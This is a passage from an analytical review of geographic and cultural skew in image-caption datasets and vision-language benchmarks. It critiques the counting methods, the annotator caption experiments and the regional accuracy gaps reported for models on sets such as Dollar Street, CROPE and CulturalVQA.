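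Whether such a skew is an error depends on the target population. For eight of the things, Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION with real-world statistics, such as the number of households for houses. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real-world share, and overrepresented if it was at least one and a half times that share. For example, a country with 3% of the world's households would be underrepresented if it had less than 2% of the house captions. For houses, 47.5% of countries were underrepresented and 14.5% were overrepresented. Averaged over the eight things, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% were overrepresented.

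The comparison for houses is the most convincing, because some of the other statistics are poor proxies. They include average elevation for mountains, jewellery exports for jewellery, and motor vehicles per person for cars. Unless it is multiplied by population, the car figure implies that Luxembourg should have as many car pictures as any large country with the same rate of ownership.

Basu and colleagues also asked whether countries with more pictures have more varied ones. They measured variety with the Vendi score,

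exp(−Σ *λᵢ* log *λᵢ*),

where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the pictures, divided by the number of pictures. The score is the exponential of an entropy and can be read as the number of effectively different pictures. For example, 100 pictures made up of four sets of 25 identical ones, with nothing in common between the sets, score 4.

A country's number of pictures correlated moderately with their variety, with an average correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B. Norway had 715 pictures of roads and a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads in scenery, while the Mexican ones also showed people and cars, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the roads themselves vary more. The score also relies on similarities computed with CLIP, which may be worse at distinguishing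 between scenes from places that were rare in its training data.

### A second audit and the case of Iceland

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, used fixed rules instead of a language model. They searched the captions and related text of five image-text collections for 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities. The score for country *c* is

*s*(*c*) = 4 × country names + 3 × nationalities + 2 × cities,

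and the country with the highest score wins. The program leaves out ties and texts with no match.

These rules are easy to check, but they ignore context. "Japanese restaurant in London" gives Japan 3 points and the United Kingdom 2, so it counts as Japanese. The program also ignores capitalization, so a "china teapot" counts as Chinese. The word list covers countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities, but not US states, so "a cabin in Colorado" has no match. Basu and colleagues instead told Gemini to assign states to the United States.

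The two audits' results are closer for regions than for countries. Europe, North America and Oceania together account for 61% to 77% of the matches in Nayeem and Rafiei's five collections, and 72% to 78% of the located captions in Basu and colleagues' three. But the top three countries account for only 27% to 38% in the first audit, compared with 48% in the second. Part of this gap may be due to the missing states, and part to Basu and colleagues looking at only 20 chosen things.

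The audits disagree most clearly about CC12M. Nayeem and Rafiei rank Iceland first, with 10.24%, ahead of the United States with 9.99%, while Basu and colleagues find the United States and the United Kingdom at the top. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated websites or clusters of similar content could explain Iceland's position.

A fault in the word list may also have inflated Iceland's count. The list includes country names in German, and the German name for Iceland is "Island". The paper describes a filter for common words that applies to cities, so English captions about islands may have counted as Icelandic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same list would cause the same error in the other four collections, where the United States leads. Checking which words triggered the Icelandic matches would show whether this error occurred.

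The ranking may also be due to chance. The percentages for the top five countries in CC12M are consistent with a sample of 1,211 matched captions, with 124 for Iceland and 121 for the United States. Larger samples would fit too, but Denmark has only two captions, so the sample is probably not very large. Canada, China, Germany and India have two captions each in RedCaps, a collection from Reddit. The US share was 14.6% in one sample of Wikipedia's English captions and 20.0% in another.

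Despite these problems, Nayeem and Rafiei also find that countries with larger economies tend to be more visible. The average rank correlation between visibility and GDP is 0.78, and because it uses ranks, a few very large economies cannot produce it alone. In a sample of French, German, Spanish and Japanese Wikipedia captions, the US share fell to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still had 53.5%. Two methods with such different faults are unlikely to produce the same link with GDP by accident.

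### From training collections to test sets

Nayeem and Rafiei describe these collections as benchmarks, but they are mostly training corpora. A test set drawn at random from one of them has, on average, the same mix of countries as the full collection. Africa accounts for 3.8% of located images, so a random test set of 1,000 located images would include about 38 African ones. Detecting a five-point accuracy gap between regions takes about 1,090 images from each, as calculated earlier, so the test set would need almost 29,000 images to include enough from Africa.

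Most test-makers choose their images more deliberately, which weakens inferences from a corpus audit to their tests. Selection can reduce or increase the geographic skew, and a corpus audit cannot show which. The audits of web captions also provide little direct evidence about COCO and Flickr30k. Data on where Flickr photographs come from is better evidence for those two datasets. Test-makers who commission new photographs choose the mix of countries themselves.

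Direct counts for evaluation sets are therefore more useful:

- **COCO.** Wang and colleagues located some of its pictures of people through Flickr. North America and Europe supplied 85.5% of those showing people with lighter skin and 58.2% of those showing people with darker skin. A test set can thus include many people with darker skin and still have few pictures from Africa or South Asia.
- **Dollar Street.** This set shows household items from homes at different income levels. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts 21,876 images, of which 52% are from Asia, 18% from Africa, 17% from the Americas and 13% from Europe. That is fairly close to the regions' shares of world population. But 55% of the African images come from low-income homes and none of the European ones do, so comparing the two regions also compares rich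 and poor. According to DeVries and colleagues, the pictures come from 264 homes in 54 countries, or about five homes per country.
- **GeoDE.** Its makers built this set to test object recognition across regions. *GeoDiv* (2026) lists 13,838 of its images, covering ten kinds of object. Nigeria has the most, with 2,018, while the United States and India have none. The selection is useful for comparing the countries it includes, but it cannot show how well a model does in the two that are missing.
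- **A street-view test.** *From Pixels to Places* (2025) describes a set for testing whether models can guess a photograph's location. Its makers sampled by region to increase variety, but the United States and Germany still came out on top, because the platforms that supplied the pictures had more from those countries.

For MMBench, MME, SEED-Bench and MMMU, all popular general tests, the available evidence is a statement in *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) that they rely mainly on the English-speaking web or generic object datasets. The paper gives no count by country. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* reports that about two-thirds of multilingual benchmarks mainly test whether a model gives consistent results across translated texts, and that many use mostly Western pictures, some more than ten years old. A test can therefore cover many languages while showing the same few countries.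 Newer datasets aim to cover more of the world. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes items on 144 countries.

### Who takes the photographs

A count of pictures by country also doesn't show who took them. YFCC100M, the Flickr collection that overlaps with Visual Genome, has pictures from 196 countries. Wang and colleagues estimated that in about 47% of those countries, visitors took most of the pictures.

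The 47% is a rough estimate. They had no direct record of where the photographers lived, so they inferred it from the language of the text and the content of the tags. A Dutch photographer who writes in English may be mistaken for a visitor to the Netherlands, and a British tourist in Kenya, where English is an official language, may be mistaken for a local.

In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for the name of each African country and compared four of these countries with European countries of similar population. They also used the home locations listed in Flickr users' profiles.

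| Pair | Geotagged pictures, African country | Geotagged pictures, European country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone and Switzerland | 7,303 | 129,518 | 18 |
| Central African Republic and Finland | 2,954 | 119,901 | 41 |
| Lesotho and Slovenia | 5,121 | 86,630 | 17 |
| Djibouti and Cyprus | 5,179 | 77,826 | 15 |

Searching by country name is unreliable. Only 5% of the geotagged results for "Chad" came from Chad, while 55% came from the United States, perhaps because Chad is also a man's name.

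In samples of 2,000 pictures per country, mostly from Flickr's early years, foreigners took about 73% of the pictures from Sierra Leone and 41% of those from Switzerland. Across all the pictures, the figures were about 81% and 58%, so foreigners took most of the pictures even in Switzerland. The gap between the two countries remains, but its size depends on the period. Photographers' profiles can also be misleading, for example when an emigrant takes pictures on a visit home.

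It is less clear how much the photographer's origin changes what the pictures show. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to look for visual differences between locals' and tourists' pictures and found nothing notable. Naggita and colleagues had workers label 16,000 pictures and found that about 90% showed public places and 78% were outdoors, in both Africa and Europe. They suggest the pictures may be similar because people of similar backgrounds take them in both places. But labels this broad would not capture most of the ways a resident's picture of a street might differ from a tourist's.

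The shortage of household pictures is easier to establish. If the Central African Republic's 2,954 pictures follow the African average, about 290 show private settings. Around 80% of the African pictures are marked "all rights reserved", which would leave fewer than 60 private scenes that a dataset-maker could freely consider, and hardly any of those would show a charcoal stove.

Country averages also hide differences within each country. Naggita and colleagues matched the pictures to local wealth estimates and found that most came from areas of medium wealth and the fewest from poor ones. In Algeria, the pictures came mainly from wealthy areas in major cities, while in Madagascar they came from poor areas along the main roads near national parks.

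### What a location leaves out

Audits by country classify a photograph by where it was taken, so a hotel lobby in Nairobi counts as Kenyan and a Kenyan family's dinner in London counts as British. The results also depend on which categories are counted. Basu and colleagues left out broad categories such as food and festivals because they take different forms in different cultures. This makes countries easier to compare, but it excludes some of the categories for which a balanced count by country is the weakest evidence of good representation. For example, a hundred pictures of food from each country could still omit most of what people there eat.

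Tags have similar problems. Wang and colleagues found that in YFCC100M, "dish" tends to mean food in East Asia, while elsewhere it often means a plate or a satellite dish. They also found that "mosque" makes up about 30 times as large a share of the tags in Iran as in other countries, but note that this may be accurate because Iran may have more mosques. The tags and coordinates alone are not enough to judge whether this is a fair picture of life in Iran.

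*Beyond Words* (2025) points out that dress, rituals and artefacts carry meanings that are hard to put into words. Whether an evaluation set tests those meanings depends on the questions as well as the pictures. A photograph of an Indian wedding might come with the question "How many people are there?" or "Why are the couple exchanging garlands?" An audit by country would count both items as Indian, but only the second requires knowledge of the ceremony.

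## Experiments on how annotators describe images

Many tests take their questions and correct answers from image captions, as SugarCrepe does with COCO's captions. Whether a test includes a question about why a couple are exchanging garlands can therefore depend on whether anyone mentioned the garlands when describing the photograph. Several groups have studied what people leave out of captions, what they add, and how far this depends on the instructions and on who is writing.

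### What goes without saying

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, define reporting bias as a discrepancy between reality and how text describes it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. A program they ran to extract general knowledge from text produced 934,721 statements that a person may have eyes, but only 1,568 that a person may have a spleen.

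They explain this partly with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, people write "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". People also prefer to write about what interests others, so plane crashes get more mentions than motorcycle crashes, which are far more common per mile travelled.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. Given a photograph of six cats asleep on a sofa with a dog to their right, most people would write something like "A group of cats and a dog on a sofa". They would probably not write any of the following.

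| Unlikely caption | Why people would avoid it |
|---|---|
| "Six cats and a dog on a sofa" | Counting takes effort, and few readers need the exact number |
| "The cats are to the left of the dog" | This makes the position sound important, and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's |
| "There are no parrots on the sofa" | Nobody had suggested that there might be |
| "The dog will get up after its nap" | This is either obvious or more than the writer can know |

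Knowing what a description is for would change what the writer chooses to mention. For example, someone checking that all the cats had come home would want to know how many there were. But captioning tasks rarely give the writer a purpose, and *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) attributes part of the variety in captions to dataset-makers not telling writers what the descriptions are for.

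### The same photographs with four sets of instructions

Kamath and colleagues first measured how often captions in existing collections contain four kinds of content. They searched for "left of", "right of", "under" and "on top of" for spatial content, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for temporal content. They then read 100 matches of each kind from each collection to estimate how many were genuine. In "jeans under $25", for example, "under" refers to price rather than location.

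In LAION, whose captions are alt-text from the web, an estimated 0.1% of captions have genuine spatial content, 1.7% counting, 0.1% negation and 0.2% temporal content. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Spatial language is a small proportion of LAION, but this version has about two billion captions, so 0.1% is still about two million. In COCO, the shares were 3.7% for spatial content, 10.4% for counting, and 0.1% each for negation and temporal content.

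These figures cannot show why the collections differ. COCO's photographs may contain more things worth counting than the product pictures in LAION. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the images, Kamath and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random from COCO and paid people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, to caption them under four sets of instructions. One was COCO's original wording. Two came from projects that produced training data for the open models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, and included requests for object counts and positions. In the fourth, Kamath and colleagues asked for all four kinds of content. Captions had to have at least eight words and had no maximum length.

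| Wording the writers received | Negation | Temporal | Counting | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 2% | 2% | 23% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5's | 3% | 0% | 38% | 17% |
| PixMo's (for Molmo) | 12% | 1% | 43% | 21% |
| Kamath and colleagues' own | 52% | 44% | 39% | 14% |

Every row used the same photographs, so their content cannot explain the differences between rows. Half the captions contained negation once someone asked for it, so difficulty putting it into words is unlikely to be why people leave it out.

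New writers given COCO's own wording mentioned numbers in 23% of captions, compared with 10.4% in the original dataset. That gap is nearly as large as the 16 points between the first and last rows of the table. The photographs were a random sample from COCO, so the gap probably comes from differences in the people, the pay or the encouragement to write as much as necessary. The controlled design was needed because comparing captions written under the new instructions with COCO's old captions would have mixed these differences with the effect of the wording.

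One hundred captions per row are enough to detect the large differences. If the captions are independent, COCO's wording and the researchers' own differ by 50 points for negation (95% interval about ±10), 42 for temporal content (±10), 16 for counting (±13) and 6 for spatial content (±9). The spatial difference could be chance. The captions may not be independent, because one person can write many of them and may use "not" often. Even with a design effect of 3.7, as in the earlier example of 40 concepts, the interval for negation would be only about ±20 points, but the result for counting would no longer be clear.

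Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking annotators for one kind of content does not lead them to include the others. The table mostly supports this, but the PixMo instructions raised negation from 2% to 12%, which is probably not due to chance.

Berger and Ponti (2024) reprint COCO's instructions in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*. The instructions prohibit describing things that might have happened in the future or past, so COCO's 2% temporal result reflects them as well as the writers' habits. The word list also does not count "beside" and "behind" as spatial, or "no" and "without" as negation, so a change from "beside the dog" to "left of the dog" would register as new spatial content.

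Requiring longer captions had a narrower effect, mostly adding more of what people already mentioned. Kamath and colleagues collected 50 more captions using COCO's instructions plus a 50-word minimum. Ten had spatial content and 25 had counting, about double the earlier rates. None had negation or temporal content, although the true rate of each could still be as high as about 6%.

Kamath and colleagues also tested models from 2024 and earlier on the four skills. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22% on a negation test where guessing gives 25%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on the spatial test. Even in that earlier generation of models, then, at least one of the skills that captions rarely express was no longer a general weakness.

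### Questions made from captions

Test questions made from captions can cover only what the captions mention. At the rates in the table, 1,000 captions would contain about 20 negations if written under COCO's instructions and about 520 if written under Kamath and colleagues' instructions. But instructions cannot add what the photographs lack. Most of the numbers in the new captions were "two" because few of the pictures showed more than two of anything, so a counting test made from these captions would mainly test whether a model can recognise pairs.

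Berger and Ponti measured how often people mention things that are plainly in the picture. They used Crossmodal-3600, which Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2022) built to test captioning models. It contains 3,600 photographs with captions in 36 languages. Berger and Ponti marked by hand which of 25 broad kinds of thing each photograph showed. For each kind, they calculated the share of captions that mentioned it when it was visible, averaged over 31 of the languages.

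| Visible in the photograph | Captions that mention it |
|---|---|
| Animals | 69% |
| Food | 67% |
| People | 66% |
| Bags | 11% |
| Clocks and watches | 9% |
| Jewellery | 7% |

Even with several captions per photograph, most visible clocks would probably go unmentioned. If each of five captions independently has a 9.3% chance of mentioning a visible clock, at least one will mention it in 39% of the photographs. The real share is probably lower, because mentions will cluster on pictures where the clock is prominent. A test made from these captions would therefore cover few of the clocks, and mostly the easy ones.

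The omissions can also produce wrong answer keys. A test-maker who wants questions whose answer is "no" might ask "Is there a clock?" about photographs whose captions don't mention one. Some of those photographs will show a clock, and a model that correctly answers "yes" will be marked wrong. Labels separate from the captions can prevent this, but only for the kinds of things they cover. Visual Genome's labels cover far more than COCO's, although activities are rare among its relations.

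### What writers add

Captions also contain things nobody could see in the picture. Flickr30k's predecessor was built on the belief that writers who knew nothing about a photograph would describe only what was visible. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) challenges this with a picture of a blond young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed. One of its five captions describes roughly that. The other four describe the pair as colleagues, and one reads "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture". None of the captions mention the two soap dispensers in the photograph.

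Van Miltenburg sorted annotators' guesses into six types: what people are doing, what they are trying to achieve, their ethnicity, how they are related, their job or status, and what event is taking place. The types came from reading part of the dataset, so they do not show how common each kind of guess is.

Van Miltenburg looked at all 697 photographs whose captions include the word "baby" and classified the babies by appearance. At least one caption mentioned race or ethnicity for 5 of the 504 white babies (1%), 3 of the 66 Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the 36 Black babies (11%). The counts are small, but the gap between the Asian and Black babies combined (7 of 102) and the white babies (5 of 504) would be very unlikely if race made no difference. The annotators apparently treated white as the default and so didn't mention it.

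When a test scores a model's caption by its similarity to the human captions, these guesses become part of the standard. For the image of the young woman and the man, "a boss and an employee" would match most of the human captions better than "two people facing each other", though only the second is certainly true. Collecting more captions removes one person's odd idea but not a stereotype that most annotators share.

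### When the writer does not recognise the object

*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, German and Dutch captions of the same 1,014 Flickr30k photographs, with five captions per photograph in each language. Among many similarities, writers in all three languages guessed at family relationships and mentioned ethnicity mainly for people who were not white.

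Negation was rare in all three languages, with 27 cases in English, 20 in German and 11 in Dutch among 5,070 captions per language. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call these rates approximately the same, although the gap between 27 and 11 is larger than chance would usually produce. Even the English rate is only about 0.5%, consistent with the low figures for COCO and LAION.

The clearest differences came from familiarity with the subject of the photograph. One photograph shows the back of a street organ, a large mechanical instrument on wheels, in a Dutch shopping street. All five Dutch writers and two of the Germans named it. The American writers described a "yellow truck", a "strange looking wood trailer" or an "unusual looking vehicle". The Americans did better with a photograph of a man in a Denver Broncos football jersey. Two of them recognised the team, and three used the word "tailgating",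 which means having a party in the car park before a game. No German or Dutch writer identified the jersey.

Descriptions of sports showed the same pattern. In each of the seven photographs of American football, at least one Dutch writer mistook the game for rugby, and in each of the three photographs of rugby, at least one American called it soccer or football. Van Miltenburg and colleagues chose these cases after looking through the whole set, so the cases show that familiarity can matter, but not how often it does.

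If a test-maker used the American captions for the street organ to write the question "What kind of vehicle is this?" with the answer "truck", a model that correctly answered "street organ" would be marked wrong. Translating the question and answer into Dutch would not fix the mistake.

Instructions can also hide the annotators' point of view. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recount that when Miyazaki and Shimizu first collected Japanese captions for COCO photographs, the annotators often used words such as "foreign" and "overseas". Miyazaki and Shimizu then changed the guidelines to prevent this. The final captions were more like the English ones but no longer showed that the pictures looked foreign to the annotators.

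### How much the language changes

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023), Ye, Santy and colleagues tried to measure such differences. They took Crossmodal-3600 captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean and translated them into English with GPT-4. They then used a language model to break each caption into objects, attributes and relations. For each photograph, they merged these elements from several captions, removed duplicates and counted the rest. If speakers of different languages mention different things, captions in three languages should cover more than an equal number of captions in one language.

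They also ran a small study in which ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan described 30 photographs from Visual Genome. They compared combinations of English and Japanese captions with combinations of only English captions.

| | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmodal-3600, one language | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Crossmodal-3600, several languages | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |
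| Gain | 46% | 66% | 67% |
| Gain in the small study | 8.4% | 7.7% | 6.5% |

Ye and colleagues write that the large gains come from going from English captions to captions in English, French and Chinese, but the figures match the averages over all the languages and combinations, as shown here.

The large gains may also arise simply because the multilingual sets contain more captions. Thapliyal and colleagues list exactly two English captions for every photograph in Crossmodal-3600, and two is the usual number in most other languages. English sets therefore cannot contain three captions per photograph, while the multilingual sets combine three languages. If the first caption names two objects and each further caption adds one, two captions name three objects and three captions name four, a 33% gain without any effect of language.

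The small study avoids this problem, so its 8.4% is the better estimate of how many more objects a second language adds. But it covers only one pair of languages, and with ten writers per language, a few unusually thorough people could create a gap of that size or hide a larger one. In the examples Ye and colleagues print, the Japanese speakers mention more of the background. For one image, English speakers describe a cat stretched out on a chair, and Japanese speakers add the cushion with an owl on it.

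Ye and colleagues also report that captions in any two languages have only 63.1% of their objects in common. But the counts in the table they cite match those for captions generated by Google's Vertex software, so the figure is not evidence of how people describe images.

### Could recruitment or translation explain the differences?

Apparent differences between languages could be differences between the people researchers were able to hire. For their Dutch captions, van Miltenburg and colleagues could select workers by country but not by native language. They removed 60 participants for poor work, including many who had apparently used Google Translate. The remaining 72 wrote 10,070 captions, about 140 each.

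For Crossmodal-3600, Thapliyal and colleagues used paid professionals who could read English, and who were more reliable writers but not typical speakers. Before writing, these annotators rated machine-generated English captions of the same photographs, in batches of 15, to learn the intended style. This kept the style consistent across languages, but it may also have made the captions more alike than if the annotators had never seen the English ones.

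The small number of writers creates an error in the other direction. Berger and Ponti say that Crossmodal-3600 employed only two annotators per language. Thapliyal and colleagues specify two different annotators per photograph, which could mean a somewhat larger pool. If two people did write all the Japanese captions, then even with 3,600 photographs, the captions mostly show how those two people describe images and are weak evidence about Japanese speakers in general.

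Berger and Ponti therefore repeated one comparison on COCO, using its English captions and a separate set of Japanese captions by about 2,100 writers. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often and body parts 1.51 times as often, while the English captions mentioned furniture 1.39 times as often. This comparison largely removes the problem of too few writers, but only the English writers were told to leave out unimportant details. Given Kamath and colleagues' results, that instruction is a serious alternative explanation for the differences between the captions.

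In Crossmodal-3600, where the instructions were the same for both languages, Japanese captions mentioned clothing 3.78 times as often as English ones. The small number of writers could explain this result, and different instructions could explain the COCO result, but neither explains both. Japanese annotators therefore probably do tend to mention clothing more often, though the difference may be limited to certain garments, since only shirts were significantly more common in the Japanese captions of both collections.

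Translation is harder to rule out. Ye and colleagues asked 15 native speakers to check 30 GPT-4 translations each. The speakers rated the translations 4.68 out of 5 on average and judged that 98.4% of the important information was preserved. But models wrote all the captions they checked, and captions written by people may be less regular and harder to translate.

As a second check, Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the original language from a numerical representation of the English translation. It was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance, which suggests that translation left few traces. However, the classifier should also have been able to use any large differences in what speakers of the seven languages mentioned, so the result also suggests that differences in content are small or that the representation misses them.

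Berger and Ponti translated the captions into English with Google's software. When they checked the objects extracted from 155 captions, precision and recall were both 97%. That check began with the English text, so it could not catch translation errors. They also note that a word without an English equivalent may be translated as a more general one, which would hide the kind of knowledge that separated the Dutch writers from the Americans. They left out Bengali, Maori, Cusco Quechua, Swahili and Telugu because the translations were not good enough, so their results do not cover some of the languages about which the least is known.

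## Comparisons of models across regions and cultures

A model trained on uneven captions may perform better on some places than others. Researchers test this by giving the same model items from several regions or cultures and comparing its accuracy. These tests cover three abilities.

| Ability | Example of an item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a common object in different homes | A photograph of a family's stove | "Stove" |
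| Recognising an object specific to a culture | A photograph of a South Indian wind instrument, with the question "What is this instrument called?" | "Nadaswaram" |
| Knowing what a practice means | A guest at a celebration in Japan gives a plate decorated with four koi, and the model has to judge whether this is acceptable | Inappropriate, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death" |

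A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might call a charcoal stove a stove without knowing its local name or when people use it.

### Common objects in different homes

Dollar Street and GeoDE contain photographs of household objects from many countries. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) cite a 2019 study by DeVries and colleagues that found accuracy gaps of up to 20% between regions. To find out whether better models had narrowed such gaps, they tested 98 models on both datasets, from early ImageNet classifiers to CLIP. They defined a model's regional gap as its accuracy in the best region, Europe, minus its accuracy in the worst, Africa.

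| | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object | 96 | 40 |
| Average gap for ResNets, an older family of classifiers | 14.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Gap for the best CLIP model | 17.0 points | 6.5 points |

Each point that models gained on ImageNet was associated with an average gain of about half a point on Dollar Street, compared with 1.4 points on three other tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions, and a better ImageNet score did not predict a smaller regional gap.

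The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because a model that recognises almost nothing cannot have a large gap. If accuracy rises from 10% to 30% in Europe and from 5% to 15% in Africa, the gap triples from 5 to 15 points, although the model is twice as accurate in Europe as in Africa both before and after. Accuracy on Dollar Street was low enough for this to matter, with one ImageNet-trained model scoring only 23.5% overall. Still, there is no sign in either dataset that progress on ImageNet had closed the gap.

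Newer results are less detailed. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that dual encoders from Google's SigLIP family matched 50% to 55% of Dollar Street photographs and 91% to 95% of GeoDE photographs with the correct label names. It also reports that SigLIP 2 "slightly" reduced the largest difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income levels, but this does not show whether the gap between Europe and Africa has changed.

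### Income, image quality and labels

Income could explain much of the regional gap on Dollar Street, since its African images tend to show poorer homes than its European ones. Suppose that half of a dataset's African images and none of its European ones show low-income homes. Suppose also that a model is right on 50% of images from low-income homes and 75% of images from other homes, whatever the region. It would score 75% for Europe and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 75 = 62.5% for Africa, a 12.5-point gap due entirely to income.

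Comparing African and European homes with similar incomes would remove this problem if the dataset has enough images of such homes from both regions. The smaller gaps on GeoDE fit the income explanation, but GeoDE also differs in its objects, countries and collection method.

Richards and colleagues doubt that image quality explains the gaps, because earlier studies found it consistent across regions in both datasets. But images from regions with similar average quality can still differ in lighting, clutter or object size. Comparing images that match on those features would be a stronger test.

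Many of the models could answer only with one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers needed a list of which ImageNet categories count as correct for each Dollar Street object. Richards and colleagues took the model that had scored 23.5% and retrained only its last layer on other Dollar Street images. This layer turns the model's internal representation of an image into a label. The model's accuracy rose to 76.8%, and its regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. The rest of the model had not changed, so it must already have captured enough to tell most of the objects apart in every region. Much of the original gap came from matching what the objects look like to the right labels.

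The new layer may also have learned which labels are common in Dollar Street. That would not help much on GeoDE, yet the same retrained model improved there from 65.4% to 77.0%, and its gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

The test set-up affects newer models' scores too. One SigLIP 2 model scored 50.5% on Dollar Street when it matched images with label names, but 13.1% when it learned the categories from ten examples each. A model's gap can also depend on the dataset. DINOv2, a mid-sized model from Meta, had the smallest GeoDE gap of all 98 models, at 2.5 points, but a large gap on Dollar Street.

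### Objects specific to a culture

Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *CROPE*, tested recognition of culture-specific objects with 1,060 yes/no questions. Native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Chinese drew up lists of objects, and for each language the researchers kept the 40 with Wikipedia articles in the fewest languages. The thavil, a drum, has articles in 11 languages, compared with 267 for the cat. A model might be shown a thavil and asked whether it is a tambourine.

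The CROPE results were compared with results on POPE, an existing test that asks whether common objects are present in a picture. The scores below are F1 scores, which prevent a model from doing well by always giving the same answer. Always answering "no" would score about 32 on CROPE.

| Model | Common objects (POPE) | Culture-specific objects (CROPE) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.9 | 74.1 |
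| Llama 3.2 Vision | 85.1 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 88.9 |

Every model except GPT-4o did worse on the culture-specific objects, but the questions about them also used more confusing alternatives. CROPE's wrong objects were chosen because they resemble the right one or have a similar use, with preference given to those most likely to fool another model, PaliGemma. POPE's questions are about things that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Asking whether a guitar is a ukulele would be a better match for asking whether a thavil is a tambourine. Without such questions, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar objects and how much from the more confusing alternatives.

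Differences in model performance between cultures also do not match the amount of text available in each language. Models did reasonably well on objects from the Swahili and Turkish lists and worse on those from the Chinese list, although Chinese is far better represented online than Swahili. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the supply of captioned images may differ from the supply of text.

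### What practices mean

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, which has 2,378 questions about images from 11 countries. Annotators wrote questions that would be easy for people from their own culture but hard for outsiders. One question asks at which famous event people often serve the dish in the image, and the answer is "Oktoberfest". Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 checks whether their answers match the annotators'.

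These were the scores in 2024 for GPT-4o and for InternVL 1.5, the best open model on average.

| Country | InternVL 1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 52.5% | 76.4% |
| Canada | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| India | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| United States | 71.4% | 66.8% |
| China | 53.0% | 65.2% |
| Germany | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Turkey | 41.4% | 59.9% |
| Iran | 30.4% | 57.4% |
| Ethiopia | 26.6% | 56.4% |
| Rwanda | 28.7% | 46.4% |
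| Nigeria | 33.9% | 43.3% |

InternVL scored 45 points lower on Ethiopia than on the United States, while GPT-4o scored only 10 points lower. A gap as large as InternVL's would be expected if models learn from the geographically skewed captions that Basu and colleagues describe, but the scores alone are not enough to establish the cause. GPT-4o scored highest on Brazil, nearly 10 points above the United States. Awal and colleagues think this may be because the Brazilian questions often require only a rough idea of what is in the picture. A text-only model did exceptionally well on them when given the names of objects identified by Google Lens.

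The annotators also disagreed more on questions about some countries than others. Awal and colleagues scored each person's answer against other people's answers to the same question. People scored over 80% on questions about Iran, but only 62% on Nigeria and 56% on Rwanda, possibly because customs vary within those countries. GPT-4o's accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with people's. Its score for Rwanda was 20 points below its score for the United States, but only about 10 points below the human score for Rwanda. It scored more than 13 points below people on Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia, but less than 7 points below them on the United States and Canada. Comparing the model with the human score for each country therefore reduces some of the gaps between countries but does not remove them.

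Awal and colleagues also checked whether question length, as a stand-in for difficulty, could explain the differences between countries. Length correlated only weakly with accuracy for most models, but the correlation averaged −0.52 for GPT-4o and Gemini. With only 11 countries, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and length is an imperfect measure of difficulty because short questions can be very hard. The check therefore neither confirms nor rules out that difficulty differed between countries.

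Some countries also have few questions. The percentages for Germany imply only 39, so GPT-4o's score of 61.5% has a 95% interval of about ±15 points. That score is 15 points higher than the one for Rwanda, but the difference could be due to chance. The 23.5-point difference between the United States and Nigeria is much less likely to be, with an interval of about ±7 points.

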